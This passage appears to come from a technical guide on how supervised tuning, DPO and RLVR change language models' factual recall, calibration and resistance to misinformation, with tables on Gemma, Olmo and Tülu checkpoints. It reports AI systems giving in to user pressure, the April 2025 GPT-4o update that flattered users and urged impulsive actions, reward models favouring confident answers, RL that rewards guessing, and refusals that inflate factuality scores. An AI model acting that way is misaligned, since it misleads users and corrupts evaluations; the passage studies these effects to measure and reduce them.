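| Falcon 7B | Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

Only Mistral Instruct and Falcon Instruct have higher faithfulness but lower factuality. Factuality rose in four of the seven tuned models, although the average gain of 1.1 points depends entirely on Vicuna. The table is weak evidence of a general trade-off between faithfulness and factuality.

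The strongest evidence of lost recall comes from Khalil and Mourad (2026). In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, they asked four pairs of base and tuned models for the areas of 100 places. They used incomplete sentences such as "The area of X is", sampled 8 to 12 answers to each, and counted the most frequent answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. The base version of Gemma 3 27B got 88% right, while the tuned version got 58% with the same kind of prompt and 59% in its chat format. Gemma 3 12B fell from 72% to 32% with incomplete sentences and to 37% in its chat format.

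Two other pairs, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo, lost only eight points in chat. With 100 questions, a difference of that size could be chance. The scores are also slightly too high, because Khalil and Mourad chose the best wording for each model using the same questions they scored it on. Neither problem is large enough to explain a loss of 30 points.

They then built a complete system for a public competition on factual recall that allowed neither web search nor fine-tuning. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 as a base model and 0.568 as a tuned model, even though the tuned system had detailed instructions, worked examples and an extra yes-or-no check. The gap was wider for areas (0.820 and 0.617) and much smaller for the countries that border a given country (0.958 and 0.946). A developer who tests only familiar facts may therefore miss a loss of recall.

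### Comparisons that found gains

Kulkarni and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced false or unsupported output. They compared base and tuned models on TruthfulQA, 817 questions chosen because people often answer them with a popular misconception, and on FaithDial, conversations in which the model has to rely on a supplied text. The models' scores differed significantly on all nine automatic measures for TruthfulQA and on seven of the nine for FaithDial. But they report p-values without the size of the gains, so a developer can't tell how much improvement to expect.

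The judge, GPT-4, may also have favored the tuned models. It was instructed to put any answer that went beyond the reference, even one fully consistent with it, in a category that Kulkarni and colleagues counted as hallucinated. A base model often keeps writing after it has answered, so its answer could be counted as hallucinated just because of the extra text.

Kulkarni and colleagues wanted to recheck earlier evidence that instruction tuning reduces hallucinations, for which they cite the 2022 InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. Khalil and Mourad cite the same paper to support the claim that instruction tuning can impair other abilities. Both claims can be true, because a model can stick more closely to a supplied text and still get worse at something else.

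Other comparisons found gains from tuning without using long answers or a model as judge. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models and their tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The tuned version was more accurate in all six pairs. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests knowledge of how things are distributed in real populations. Its tuned models equaled or beat their base versions in every model family, though all of them did poorly.

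### Why the findings conflict

Differences between tasks explain much of the conflict, because a tuned model can score higher than its base model on one test and lower on another. Gemma 3 27B lost 30 points on the area questions after tuning, but its MMLU accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.4%, and it did at least as well as its base model on the distribution questions. MMLU questions come with answer options, while the area questions do not. Similarly, Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat scored slightly higher than their base models on factuality in Hong and colleagues' tests but far lower on the trick questions in Med-HALT.

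Measurement differences also matter, especially when a score combines several abilities. Hong and colleagues' faithfulness score includes tests of following detailed instructions, which instruction tuning is meant to improve. In the Mistral pair, most of the faithfulness gain came from these tests and from summaries, while most of the factuality loss came from answering questions and detecting false statements. A developer who saw only the two averages could conclude that the model had become better at using documents when it had mainly become better at following instructions. Refusals can also improve one measure and worsen another, as with the Gemma models mentioned earlier.

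The question format can put either model at a disadvantage. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), tuned models did better on school mathematics when the prompt contained worked examples. Without examples, the tuned Llama 3 70B did worse than its base version by a reported 32.7%, and Kimi K2 by 31.2%. The comparison is uneven because the base models used a special decoding method that draws out written reasoning, while the tuned models answered several times.

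However, prompt format does not explain the main results above. A prompt format that handicaps the base model could only hide losses from tuning. Khalil and Mourad tested whether an unfamiliar prompt hurts the tuned model and found almost the same score in both formats. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the base and tuned models the same plain-text prompt and still measured an average improvement of 3.7 points on MMLU. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by only another 1.1 points.

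The last difficulty is that a released "instruct" or "chat" model has often been through preference tuning and reinforcement learning as well. Pal and colleagues, for example, attribute Llama 2 Chat's results to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared base and tuned models from six families, but only OLMo 2 had every intermediate stage published at matching sizes. Most of the comparisons in this section therefore measure the effect of the supplier's whole tuning process.

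The results would still conflict if the stages were separated. Mistral Instruct and OpenHermes both came from Mistral 7B through supervised tuning, but factuality fell by 4.7 points in one and rose by 2.0 in the other. Khalil and Mourad likewise found a much smaller loss in Gemma 2 27B than in Gemma 3 27B, two models of the same size from the same company. The effect of a tuning run depends on its data and settings, so a result for someone else's model is a poor substitute for testing one's own. The test should use the checkpoint saved directly after supervised tuning.

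### Confidence can get worse while accuracy improves

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that tuning increased average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, from 68.1% to 71.8%. It also roughly tripled average expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy), from 0.062 to 0.193, an increase of 13.1 percentage points. The chat template added another 2.7 points.

The increase in expected calibration error (ECE) varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B. In all three families, it rose more in the smaller model than in the larger one.

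These figures use the probabilities that the model assigns to the four answer letters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tried three ways of asking the model how confident it was in each option. Average ECE over the six pairs was as follows:

| Source of the confidence figure | Base model | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
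| Probability of "true" when asked whether the option is correct | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Verbal rating, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Every method shows a loss after tuning, but stated confidence was already poor in the base models. One reason is that the models did not treat the options as alternatives. When a tuned model rated each option as if it had given that answer itself, the four ratings added up to an average of 198% to 315%, depending on the method.

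The models gave an answer 16 to 27 points more confidence, depending on the method, when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8 to 22 points. A developer can therefore get better confidence figures without retraining by copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be correct.

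Supervised tuning alone can cause overconfidence. In the Tülu 3 series described earlier, confident errors rose sharply after that stage. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also finds poor calibration after supervised tuning on general instruction data. Label smoothing, which trains the model to assign a little probability to tokens other than the one in the example, reduced calibration error for every model and data set tested, with little loss of accuracy.

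Supervised tuning on a narrow task can improve calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models learned to output a single decision, and supervised tuning lowered their expected calibration error (ECE) to about 7% on common-sense questions and 4% on content moderation. The improvement carried over to data unlike the training examples. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised tuning of a finished Qwen 3 4B chat model produced an ECE of 3.4%, although the training data covered all seven tasks in the test.

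The difference plausibly comes from the type of answer used in training. When each example is a question and a short decision, the training loss directly penalizes overconfidence in a wrong decision. General instruction data consists mostly of long answers whose tokens concern wording and style, so it does little to train the model to judge whether an exam answer is right.

The same narrow tuning can still reduce accuracy. In *Know When You're Wrong*, training on the original solutions to a set of mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on solutions distilled from the model itself raised it to 94.6%. A developer who checked only calibration could miss such a loss.

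Calibration can also change between two checkpoints of the same run. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures how well several confidence scores track output quality, with higher figures being better. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the figure for average token probability rose from 0.064 to 0.364 after one epoch, then fell slightly to 0.345. The figure for another score fell from 0.094 to −0.039 after one epoch and −0.238 at the end, so higher confidence now tended to mean a worse answer. A confidence threshold for accepting answers therefore needs to be tested again after tuning, and even after each additional epoch.

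### Accepting false information from users

Users often paste in documents that contain mistakes, and a tuned model may repeat the mistakes even if it would answer correctly without the document. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. One question is which state was the first in the United States. The answer is Delaware, but the paragraph argues for Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607.

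Han and colleagues asked each question without the paragraph and kept the questions the model answered correctly. They then added the paragraph in the same message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message attributed to the model. The acceptance rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the option the paragraph supported. The table averages this rate over three question sets and four open models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral).

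| Position of the false paragraph | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Same message as the question | 48.1% | 64.4% |
| Separate user message | 53.7% | 74.8% |
| Message attributed to the model | 63.2% | 67.8% |

Acceptance rose in all four models on all three question sets when the text came in a separate user message. It rose less when the text was attributed to the model, which suggests that tuning mainly increases the influence of the user's messages. Qwen 2.5 was an exception, since its tuned version still accepted more from messages attributed to it than from the user's messages.

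These results are difficult to interpret because the models were prompted to choose the correct answer "based on the document". A model that chose Virginia was arguably doing as asked. NQ-Swap, one of the faithfulness tests described earlier, would count this behavior as correct. The same change after tuning can therefore raise a model's faithfulness score and lower its score for resisting false information.

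Han and colleagues partly addressed this by adding an instruction to use the model's own knowledge if the document appeared wrong. On one question set, GPT-4o's average acceptance rate fell by 69% relative to its earlier level, so following instructions probably accounted for much of its earlier acceptance. GPT-4o mini's rate fell by 20%, and the rates of the four open models barely changed. A warning in the prompt may protect a strong model but cannot be relied on to protect a small one.

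De Marez and colleagues tested a simpler kind of pressure on 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights. Each model chose between a true and a false answer, and the prompt contained a claim in favor of the false one but no instruction to rely on it. They counted only questions that the model got right without pressure. Across all models, a claim attributed to an expert changed the answer in 55% of trials. A claim from a user who was "very sure" changed it in 47%, and one from a user who was "very unsure" in 17%. Saying that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, changed it in fewer than 1%.

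In this test, tuning could make small models easier to mislead but usually made large ones harder to mislead. To explain this, De Marez and colleagues measure a model's preference for the truth as

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

The answer changes when pressure lowers S from above zero to below it. Suppose a base model gives the true answer a probability of 80% and the false one 20%, so that S is 1.39. Pressure that lowers S by 1.5 changes the answer. If the tuned model gives them 95% and 5%, S is 2.94, and the answer stays correct even if pressure lowers S by 2. Tuning helped mostly by raising S before any pressure was applied.

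This may be partly the same change that damages calibration. De Marez and colleagues kept only questions on which the model preferred the truth, and on those questions more extreme probabilities help it resist pressure. On questions the model gets wrong, more extreme probabilities make it more confident in its error. Resistance to pressure is therefore a poor sign of good calibration, and the developer has to measure both.

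### Reading the new scores

The table lists patterns that a developer may find after supervised tuning, with a further test for each.

| Change from the base model | What it suggests | Test that would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness up, factuality down | The model may rely more on the prompt and recall less, or the average may mostly reflect better instruction following | Score document questions and instruction following separately; ask factual questions without a document, using one plain-text prompt for both checkpoints |
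| Multiple-choice accuracy steady, recall down | The model can still recognize answers that it no longer produces | Sample many answers to each question and count how often the right one appears at all |
| Accuracy up, calibration worse | The model chooses better but is too sure of its choices | Repeat without the chat template and with the answer in a user message; check whether right answers still get more confidence than wrong ones |
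| More false documents accepted | The model may be obeying the prompt or failing to use what it knows | Remove the instruction to rely on the document, then add a warning that it may be wrong |
| Longer answers, same error rate per claim | The model says more without having become less reliable | Compare the first ten claims of each answer, then ask both checkpoints for answers of equal length |

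The sampling test can miss facts that a model still knows. Tuning often concentrates probability on fewer answers, so a dozen similar samples can leave out one that the model would still give occasionally. In Khalil and Mourad's tests, the right area appeared among the samples for 95% of questions before Gemma 3 27B was tuned and 69% afterwards. For Gemma 2 27B, the share fell only from 82% to 77%. They conclude that Gemma 3 had forgotten facts, but its answers could also have become less varied. The developer should take more samples, or compute the probability of the correct answer directly, before deciding that the knowledge is gone.

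If the right answer is still common among the samples, choosing the most frequent answer may recover some of the lost accuracy. If it has become very rare, the developer can check the training examples next, starting with those that contain facts the model didn't know. If the model's confidence is too high but still separates right answers from wrong ones, the developer can rescale the confidence figures without changing the model.

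If a model's answers get longer but its error rate stays the same, the model may have improved. An answer with twenty claims and two errors gives the reader nine more true statements and one more false one than an answer with ten claims and one error. Later claims tend to be less accurate, so a model that keeps the same error rate over twice the length has probably become more accurate at comparable points in the answer. Whether the extra error is acceptable depends on how useful the nine extra true statements are to the reader. The experts' ratings of omissions and irrelevant content can help to judge this.

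## Checking again after preference tuning and reinforcement learning

A model that passed its checks after supervised tuning can still gain or lose accuracy during preference tuning and reinforcement learning. These two stages sometimes move the same score in opposite directions, and scores for long answers can rise while scores for short ones fall. The developer therefore has to repeat the full set of tests on every checkpoint.

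### Long answers from Olmo 3 after each stage

Becker and colleagues tested the three published checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B on WildHalu and on the 500 biography requests. Their figures also let us estimate how many unsupported claims each checkpoint made and calculate what FActScore would be if refusals didn't count as perfect answers.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
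| WildHalu: supported-claim rate | 77.9% | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| WildHalu: supported claims | 6,939 | 7,566 | 7,235 |
| WildHalu: unsupported claims | 1,970 | 2,310 | 1,980 |
| WildHalu: refusals | 7 | 25 | 29 |
| Biographies: supported-claim rate | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| Biographies: supported claims | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
| Biographies: unsupported claims | 10,470 | 6,210 | 4,520 |
| Biographies: refusals | 9 | 200 | 229 |
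| Biographies: FActScore, refusals fully supported | 34.7% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Biographies: FActScore, answered requests only | 33.5% | 43.8% | 49.1% |

On WildHalu, the supported-claim rate fell slightly after DPO and recovered after RLVR, though both changes are small enough to be chance. After DPO, the model made about 630 more supported claims and 340 more unsupported ones, so about 35% of the added claims were unsupported, compared with 22% of all claims after SFT. After RLVR, it made about 330 fewer claims of each kind.

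FActScore on WildHalu nevertheless rose after DPO, from 75.6% to 76.5%. The whole gain came from 18 additional refusals. On the questions the model answered, the score stayed at 75.3%.

Refusals have a much larger effect on the biography scores. They contributed 1.8 of the 34.7 points in FActScore after SFT, and 45.8 of the 72.4 points after RLVR. The points from written biographies fell from 32.9 to 26.6 because the model wrote fewer of them. The average score of the biographies it did write still rose by almost 16 points, less than half of the apparent gain of 38.

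Even those 16 points may not reflect better answers. If the model refused mainly when asked about obscure people, the remaining biographies would be about better-known people and would score higher without any change in their text. But selection can't explain everything, because the final checkpoint made 222 more supported claims than the SFT checkpoint while writing 220 fewer biographies. The average biography went from about 9 supported and 21 unsupported claims after SFT to about 18 supported and 17 unsupported claims after RLVR. Measuring how much the supported-claim rate itself improved would require comparing biographies of the people both checkpoints wrote about.

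The later stages made this model more useful for biographies and safer, in that it invented much less. A single SFT stage on examples edited by Recall Rewrite also brought gains, reaching 82.7% on WildHalu, higher than any of the three official checkpoints.

A general safety score would not have shown the change in refusals. Ettinger and colleagues report a safety average of 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after RLVR for the same three checkpoints. Declining a harmful request and declining to describe an unfamiliar person are separate behaviors, so the developer has to measure each one.

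### Short factual questions can move the other way

The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 papers also report the percentage of PopQA questions that each checkpoint answers correctly. PopQA is a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them little known.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
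| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

In all four Olmo models, accuracy rose by about four or five points after DPO and fell after RLVR. These changes are much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the test. When Ettinger and colleagues ran PopQA three times on each of 14 models, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.16 points. That figure does not include the variation from training a model a second time, but it is unlikely that all four models moved in the same direction by chance.

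RLVR lowered the smallest Olmo model's PopQA score by 6.6 points and raised its supported-claim rate on biographies by 6.1 points. These results are compatible, since RLVR also reduced the number of supported claims in both tests of long answers, and the model may have become more reliable partly by attempting less. PopQA counts only correct answers, so the score doesn't distinguish refusals from errors.

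Tülu 3's PopQA scores barely changed, except that the 70B model dropped 2.3 points after DPO. Differences in the test may explain some of the contrast with Olmo 3. The Tülu team put worked examples in the prompt (15 for the two smaller models), which encourages every checkpoint to give a short, direct answer. The Olmo team used none, so changes in answer length or in how often the model declined to answer affected the score more. The contrast may also come from Olmo's reinforcement learning, which covered more kinds of task. A developer can separate these explanations by running the questions both with and without worked examples and counting refusals each time.

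Checking only MMLU would have missed a drop in Olmo 3 Instruct 7B's accuracy on PopQA. Its PopQA accuracy rose after preference tuning and then fell by a third after reinforcement learning, while its MMLU score was 67.1 after SFT and 69.1 after both later stages. As in the comparisons of base and tuned models, multiple-choice accuracy was a poor guide to how well the model answered questions without options to choose from.

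SimpleQA can also be misleading when the model is allowed to look up answers. Ettinger and colleagues report that the same model's score rose from 74.2 after SFT to 79.8 after DPO in a test where it could search the web and open pages. Without these tools, the final checkpoint scored 3.3, so the gain after DPO reflects better use of search.

Preference tuning helps on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. In *Tülu 3*, scores rose after DPO from 46.8 to 56.1 for the 8B model and from 55.7 to 67.9 for the 70B model, then fell by at most 1.1 points after RLVR. PopQA scores did not improve, so the models probably became better at rejecting familiar falsehoods without learning or recalling more facts.

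The size of the gain depends on the preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five public preference data sets, each used to train the same OLMo 2 7B checkpoint. The model scored 48.6 on TruthfulQA after SFT and between 50.2 and 56.0 after DPO, depending on the data set. Training on a curated mixture of the sets raised the score to 58.2. MMLU stayed within about half a point of its starting value for all five. A developer who reports that "DPO improved truthfulness" should therefore also name the data set.

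### Preference pairs can teach a model to give in

A model can keep its knowledge and still become easier to talk out of a correct answer. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) call this sycophantic agreement and trace it through the training stages of Olmo 3. They asked 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A simulated user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as telling the model it was wrong and should admit its mistake. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

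For Olmo 3 7B, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed about the same after RLVR. Nothing in the preference data obviously rewarded giving in to the user. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with several turns. The user corrected a fact in 11 of these conversations, and none of the chosen answers in those 11 abandoned a correct statement to please the user.

The cause lay in which models wrote the answers, above all in the pairs that set Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B. In the pressure test, the larger model, which wrote the chosen answers, gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with the reward implied by DPO. In the notation used earlier, an answer y to a prompt x earns

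r(y) = β · log( p(y|x; θ) / p(y|x; θ₀) ).

If one teacher model, C, writes every chosen answer and another, R, writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ). Training therefore favors whatever C is more likely to write than R. This includes better reasoning and clearer explanations, but also small differences in tone or deference that a reader would not notice in any single pair.

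For sycophantic agreement, Blank and colleagues approximate this reward by

log( s_C / s_R ),

where s_C and s_R are the two teachers' own rates of giving in. For the Qwen pair, the value is log 22.5, or about 3.1. For two teachers that give in equally often it is zero, even if both do so frequently. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model with different pairs of teachers, and the formula accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the resulting rates (R² = 0.76).

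Larger teachers were usually both more capable and more sycophantic, so this correlation does not completely isolate sycophancy. Swapping the labels was a more direct test. The tuned model gave in 35% of the time when Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answers, and 0.6% of the time when those same answers were the rejected ones. However, swapping the labels is not a practical remedy, because it trains the model to prefer a far weaker model's answers.

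Blank and colleagues also tested changes that a developer might reasonably try:

| Change | Effect on sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| Use only the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, with answers from 23 models | Less than half of the increase |
| Train with SFT on the chosen answers alone | Less than half of the increase |
| Replace DPO with one of six other preference methods | As high as with DPO, or higher |
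| Remove up to 60,000 suspicious pairs | Little change |

Filtering failed because the signal was spread thinly across the whole data set. The source of the answers mattered more. In the original Tülu 3 8B, whose preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, the rate fell slightly after DPO. When the researchers used the two Qwen models to rewrite the answers to the same prompts, the rate more than doubled.

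The developer faces a conflict because preference tuning also depends on a strong contrast between the two answers. Ettinger and colleagues first tried a pool of mostly capable models and got an average benchmark score of 55.4, no better than with their older data. Including weak models in the pool and using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4. A team that wants this gain should run the pressure test on the teacher models before generating any data, and prefer two models that differ in quality but give in to pressure about equally often.

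The same mechanism might explain why Olmo 3 began refusing so many biographies after DPO. In Becker and colleagues' tests, a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 chat model refused 243 of the 500 requests. If the 32-billion version is similarly cautious and the 0.6-billion version usually invents something, training on the pairs would reward refusals. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, the same pairs taught the model both a useful caution and a harmful readiness to give in.

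A complete pressure test should also include cases where the model first answers wrongly and the user then gives the right answer. Blank and colleagues' measure counts only harmful changes of answer. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on it but would be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests whether models give less credit to sources with incoherent methods or fabricated statistics. A score of zero means that the model does not distinguish good sources from bad. For methods, Olmo 3 scored 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, 0.53 after RLVR and 0.61 after a longer run of RLVR. The paper describes this as a steady improvement, but the score clearly fell after DPO. For statistics, the score was 0.02 after SFT and never exceeded 0.06. The model did not learn to notice invented numbers at any stage, so someone who uses it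 to summarize studies has to check the figures separately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users experienced a much more visible form of sycophancy after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version on April 28.

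*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI uses signals such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT when teaching its models how to behave. It acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer just after reading it. The user often can't yet tell whether a medical or legal statement is correct, and may not find out for months, but agreement and reassurance are pleasant immediately. A reward based on these ratings can therefore favor an agreeable falsehood over an unwelcome fact, even if no user wants to be misled.

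Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users noticed the model's excessive flattery soon after its release. The checks before release had evidently not stopped it. OpenAI concluded that it should test for behavior and personality problems as it does for other safety risks. For a smaller team, this would mean writing down an acceptable rate of sycophantic agreement before tuning starts, and holding back any checkpoint that exceeds it, even if users prefer its answers.

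The episode also matters to companies that build on someone else's model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch, all under the same product name. A company that tests a model once and then relies on its name may be using a checkpoint it has never tested.

### Rewards for confidence and guessing

Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model, a separate model trained on human judgements to predict which answers people would prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. The language model being trained then learns to sound confident. Leng and colleagues proposed correcting the reward model so that it no longer raises an answer's score just for sounding confident.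 The developer can run a small test for this bias by writing a cautious and a confident version of each of a few hundred answers and comparing their scores.

Length causes a similar bias. Before the Olmo 3 team limited the length difference in its preference data, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Qwen pairs. The team therefore compared performance with answer length when it chose the final checkpoint.

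Verifiable rewards don't depend on the judge's preferences, but they can still favor guessing. Becker and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that common training and evaluation methods reward answering when uncertain and penalize admitting doubt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p on average, so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

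RLVR compares the answers within a group, which can train the model to guess rather than say it doesn't know. If one of eight answers to a hard question is a lucky guess, six are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is 0.125. The lucky guess gets a weight of +0.875, while "I don't know" gets −0.125, the same as the wrong answers. If no guess is right, the group has no effect. The pressure to guess is therefore strongest on questions with few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, where lucky guesses are common.

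A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays on average only when

p − c · (1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% likely. In the example with eight answers and a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.625. "I don't know" now gets a weight of +0.625 and each wrong answer −0.375, so training makes the honest answer more probable. The lucky guess still gets the largest weight, but over many such questions, lucky guesses are less common than errors.

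Olmo 3's refusals rose during RLVR, from 200 to 229 on biographies and from 25 to 29 on WildHalu, so it does not show the expected increase in guessing. A likely reason is that most of the rewarded prompts concerned mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, so the model had few opportunities to be rewarded for guessing obscure facts. A company that adds its own factual questions to this stage would create those opportunities, and should include the penalty from the start.

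Rewarding factuality in long answers is harder, because the reward has to depend on what the answer covers as well as how reliable it is. The table shows how four answers score under three possible rewards. The second reward is the VeriScore formula for a single answer, with K set to 10.

| Answer | Supported-claim rate, refusals count as 1 | F1@10 | True claims minus false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
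| Refusal | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One true claim | 1.00 | 0.18 | +1 |
| 18 true claims, 2 false | 0.90 | 0.95 | +16 |
| 2 true claims, 8 false | 0.20 | 0.20 | −6 |

A model trained on the supported-claim rate would learn to refuse or to make one safe claim. F1@10 corrects this, but it gives an answer with eight falsehoods more credit than a refusal, which again rewards guessing. Subtracting the number of false claims from the number of true ones avoids both problems, although it rewards a model for adding true but irrelevant details. A length limit or a separate penalty for irrelevant claims could counter that.

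The last reward also gives a quick way to compare checkpoints. On the biographies, Olmo 3 had about 5,830 more false claims than true ones after SFT and about 980 more after DPO, but about 340 more true claims than false ones after RLVR. On WildHalu, true claims exceeded false ones by about 4,970 after SFT and by about 5,250 after both later stages. If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the DPO and RLVR checkpoints are about equally good on WildHalu, but the RLVR checkpoint is better in medicine, where a false claim usually does more harm than that.

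Becker and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning aimed at factuality would add to the gains from better SFT data. The two seem complementary, since reinforcement learning can penalize the false claims a model still invents after better data has stopped training it to state facts it doesn't know. But the checker that computes the reward must be reliable, because the model produces many thousands of answers during training, and any kind of false claim that the checker regularly accepts will become more common.

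### Reasoning models and longer training

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers train them with far more reinforcement learning than ordinary chat models, so the effects of the working and the training are easy to confuse. Ettinger and colleagues' results partly separate the two, because they tested two Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Thinking before answering evidently helps a model recall facts, since reasoning raised the 8B model's PopQA accuracy from 20.4 to 24.3 and the 32B model's from 25.9 to 30.7. The scoring program checked only the final answers, so the models got no credit for mentioning the right name somewhere in their working.

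A long reinforcement learning run may work against this. The developers trained the largest Olmo reasoning model for 750 steps of RLVR for its first release, then continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | 750 steps of RLVR | 2,300 steps of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
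| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (preference of a judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Most of the loss on PopQA came in the first 750 steps. The next 1,550 steps lowered the score by only one more point, while scores for mathematics and instruction following continued to rise sharply. Recall therefore did not decline steadily as training continued. But the final model answered fewer PopQA questions correctly than it had after SFT, and a developer looking only at the average of all the tests could easily have missed this.

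Comparisons with the previous generation are also mixed. The table shows earlier chat models next to later reasoning models of similar size from the same developer. Ettinger and colleagues tested all of them.

| Earlier model | Later reasoning model | PopQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct 7B | Olmo 3 Think 7B | 25.5 → 23.7 | 30.1 → 95.1 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 37.2 → 30.9 | 49.2 → 96.2 |
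| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | 21.5 → 24.3 | 71.0 → 95.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 3 32B | 28.0 → 30.7 | 80.2 → 95.4 |

All four reasoning models are far better at mathematics, but both Olmo models recall fewer facts than their predecessors. Each generation has its own base model, so the cause may be the text the base model was trained on rather than the reasoning. A buyer can conclude only that a newer model with much better reasoning scores is not necessarily a better source of facts.

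These accuracy scores do not separate wrong answers from refusals, so they are not hallucination rates. A successor model that answers slightly more questions correctly can still give many more false answers if it declines less often.

### Choosing a checkpoint after each stage

A checkpoint that scores lower after one stage may still be worth keeping. Limiting the length of answers during DPO reduced Olmo 3's mathematics scores, because longer working helps there. But the model trained with this limit improved more steadily during RLVR and ended up better than one that had started with a higher score. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that it made better use of the limited number of tokens it was allowed. They ran reinforcement learning on two candidate DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly worse but seemed better in their own informal trials.

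The amount of preference data needs the same care. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores for competition mathematics were still rising. They did not report how factual recall changed with the amount of data. A developer can measure this by testing checkpoints saved during the stage, as with early stopping in supervised tuning.

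The last checkpoint may also be the wrong one for a particular purpose. A company that wants short factual answers from Olmo 3 Instruct 7B without web search might do better with the DPO checkpoint, which scored 20.7 on PopQA compared with 14.1 for the final model. The final model is better at competition mathematics, scoring 32.5 on AIME 2025 compared with 20.4 for the DPO checkpoint, and gives more reliable biographies. Both checkpoints are public, so the company can test each on its own questions before any further tuning.

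## Checking again after tuning for tone or a narrow task

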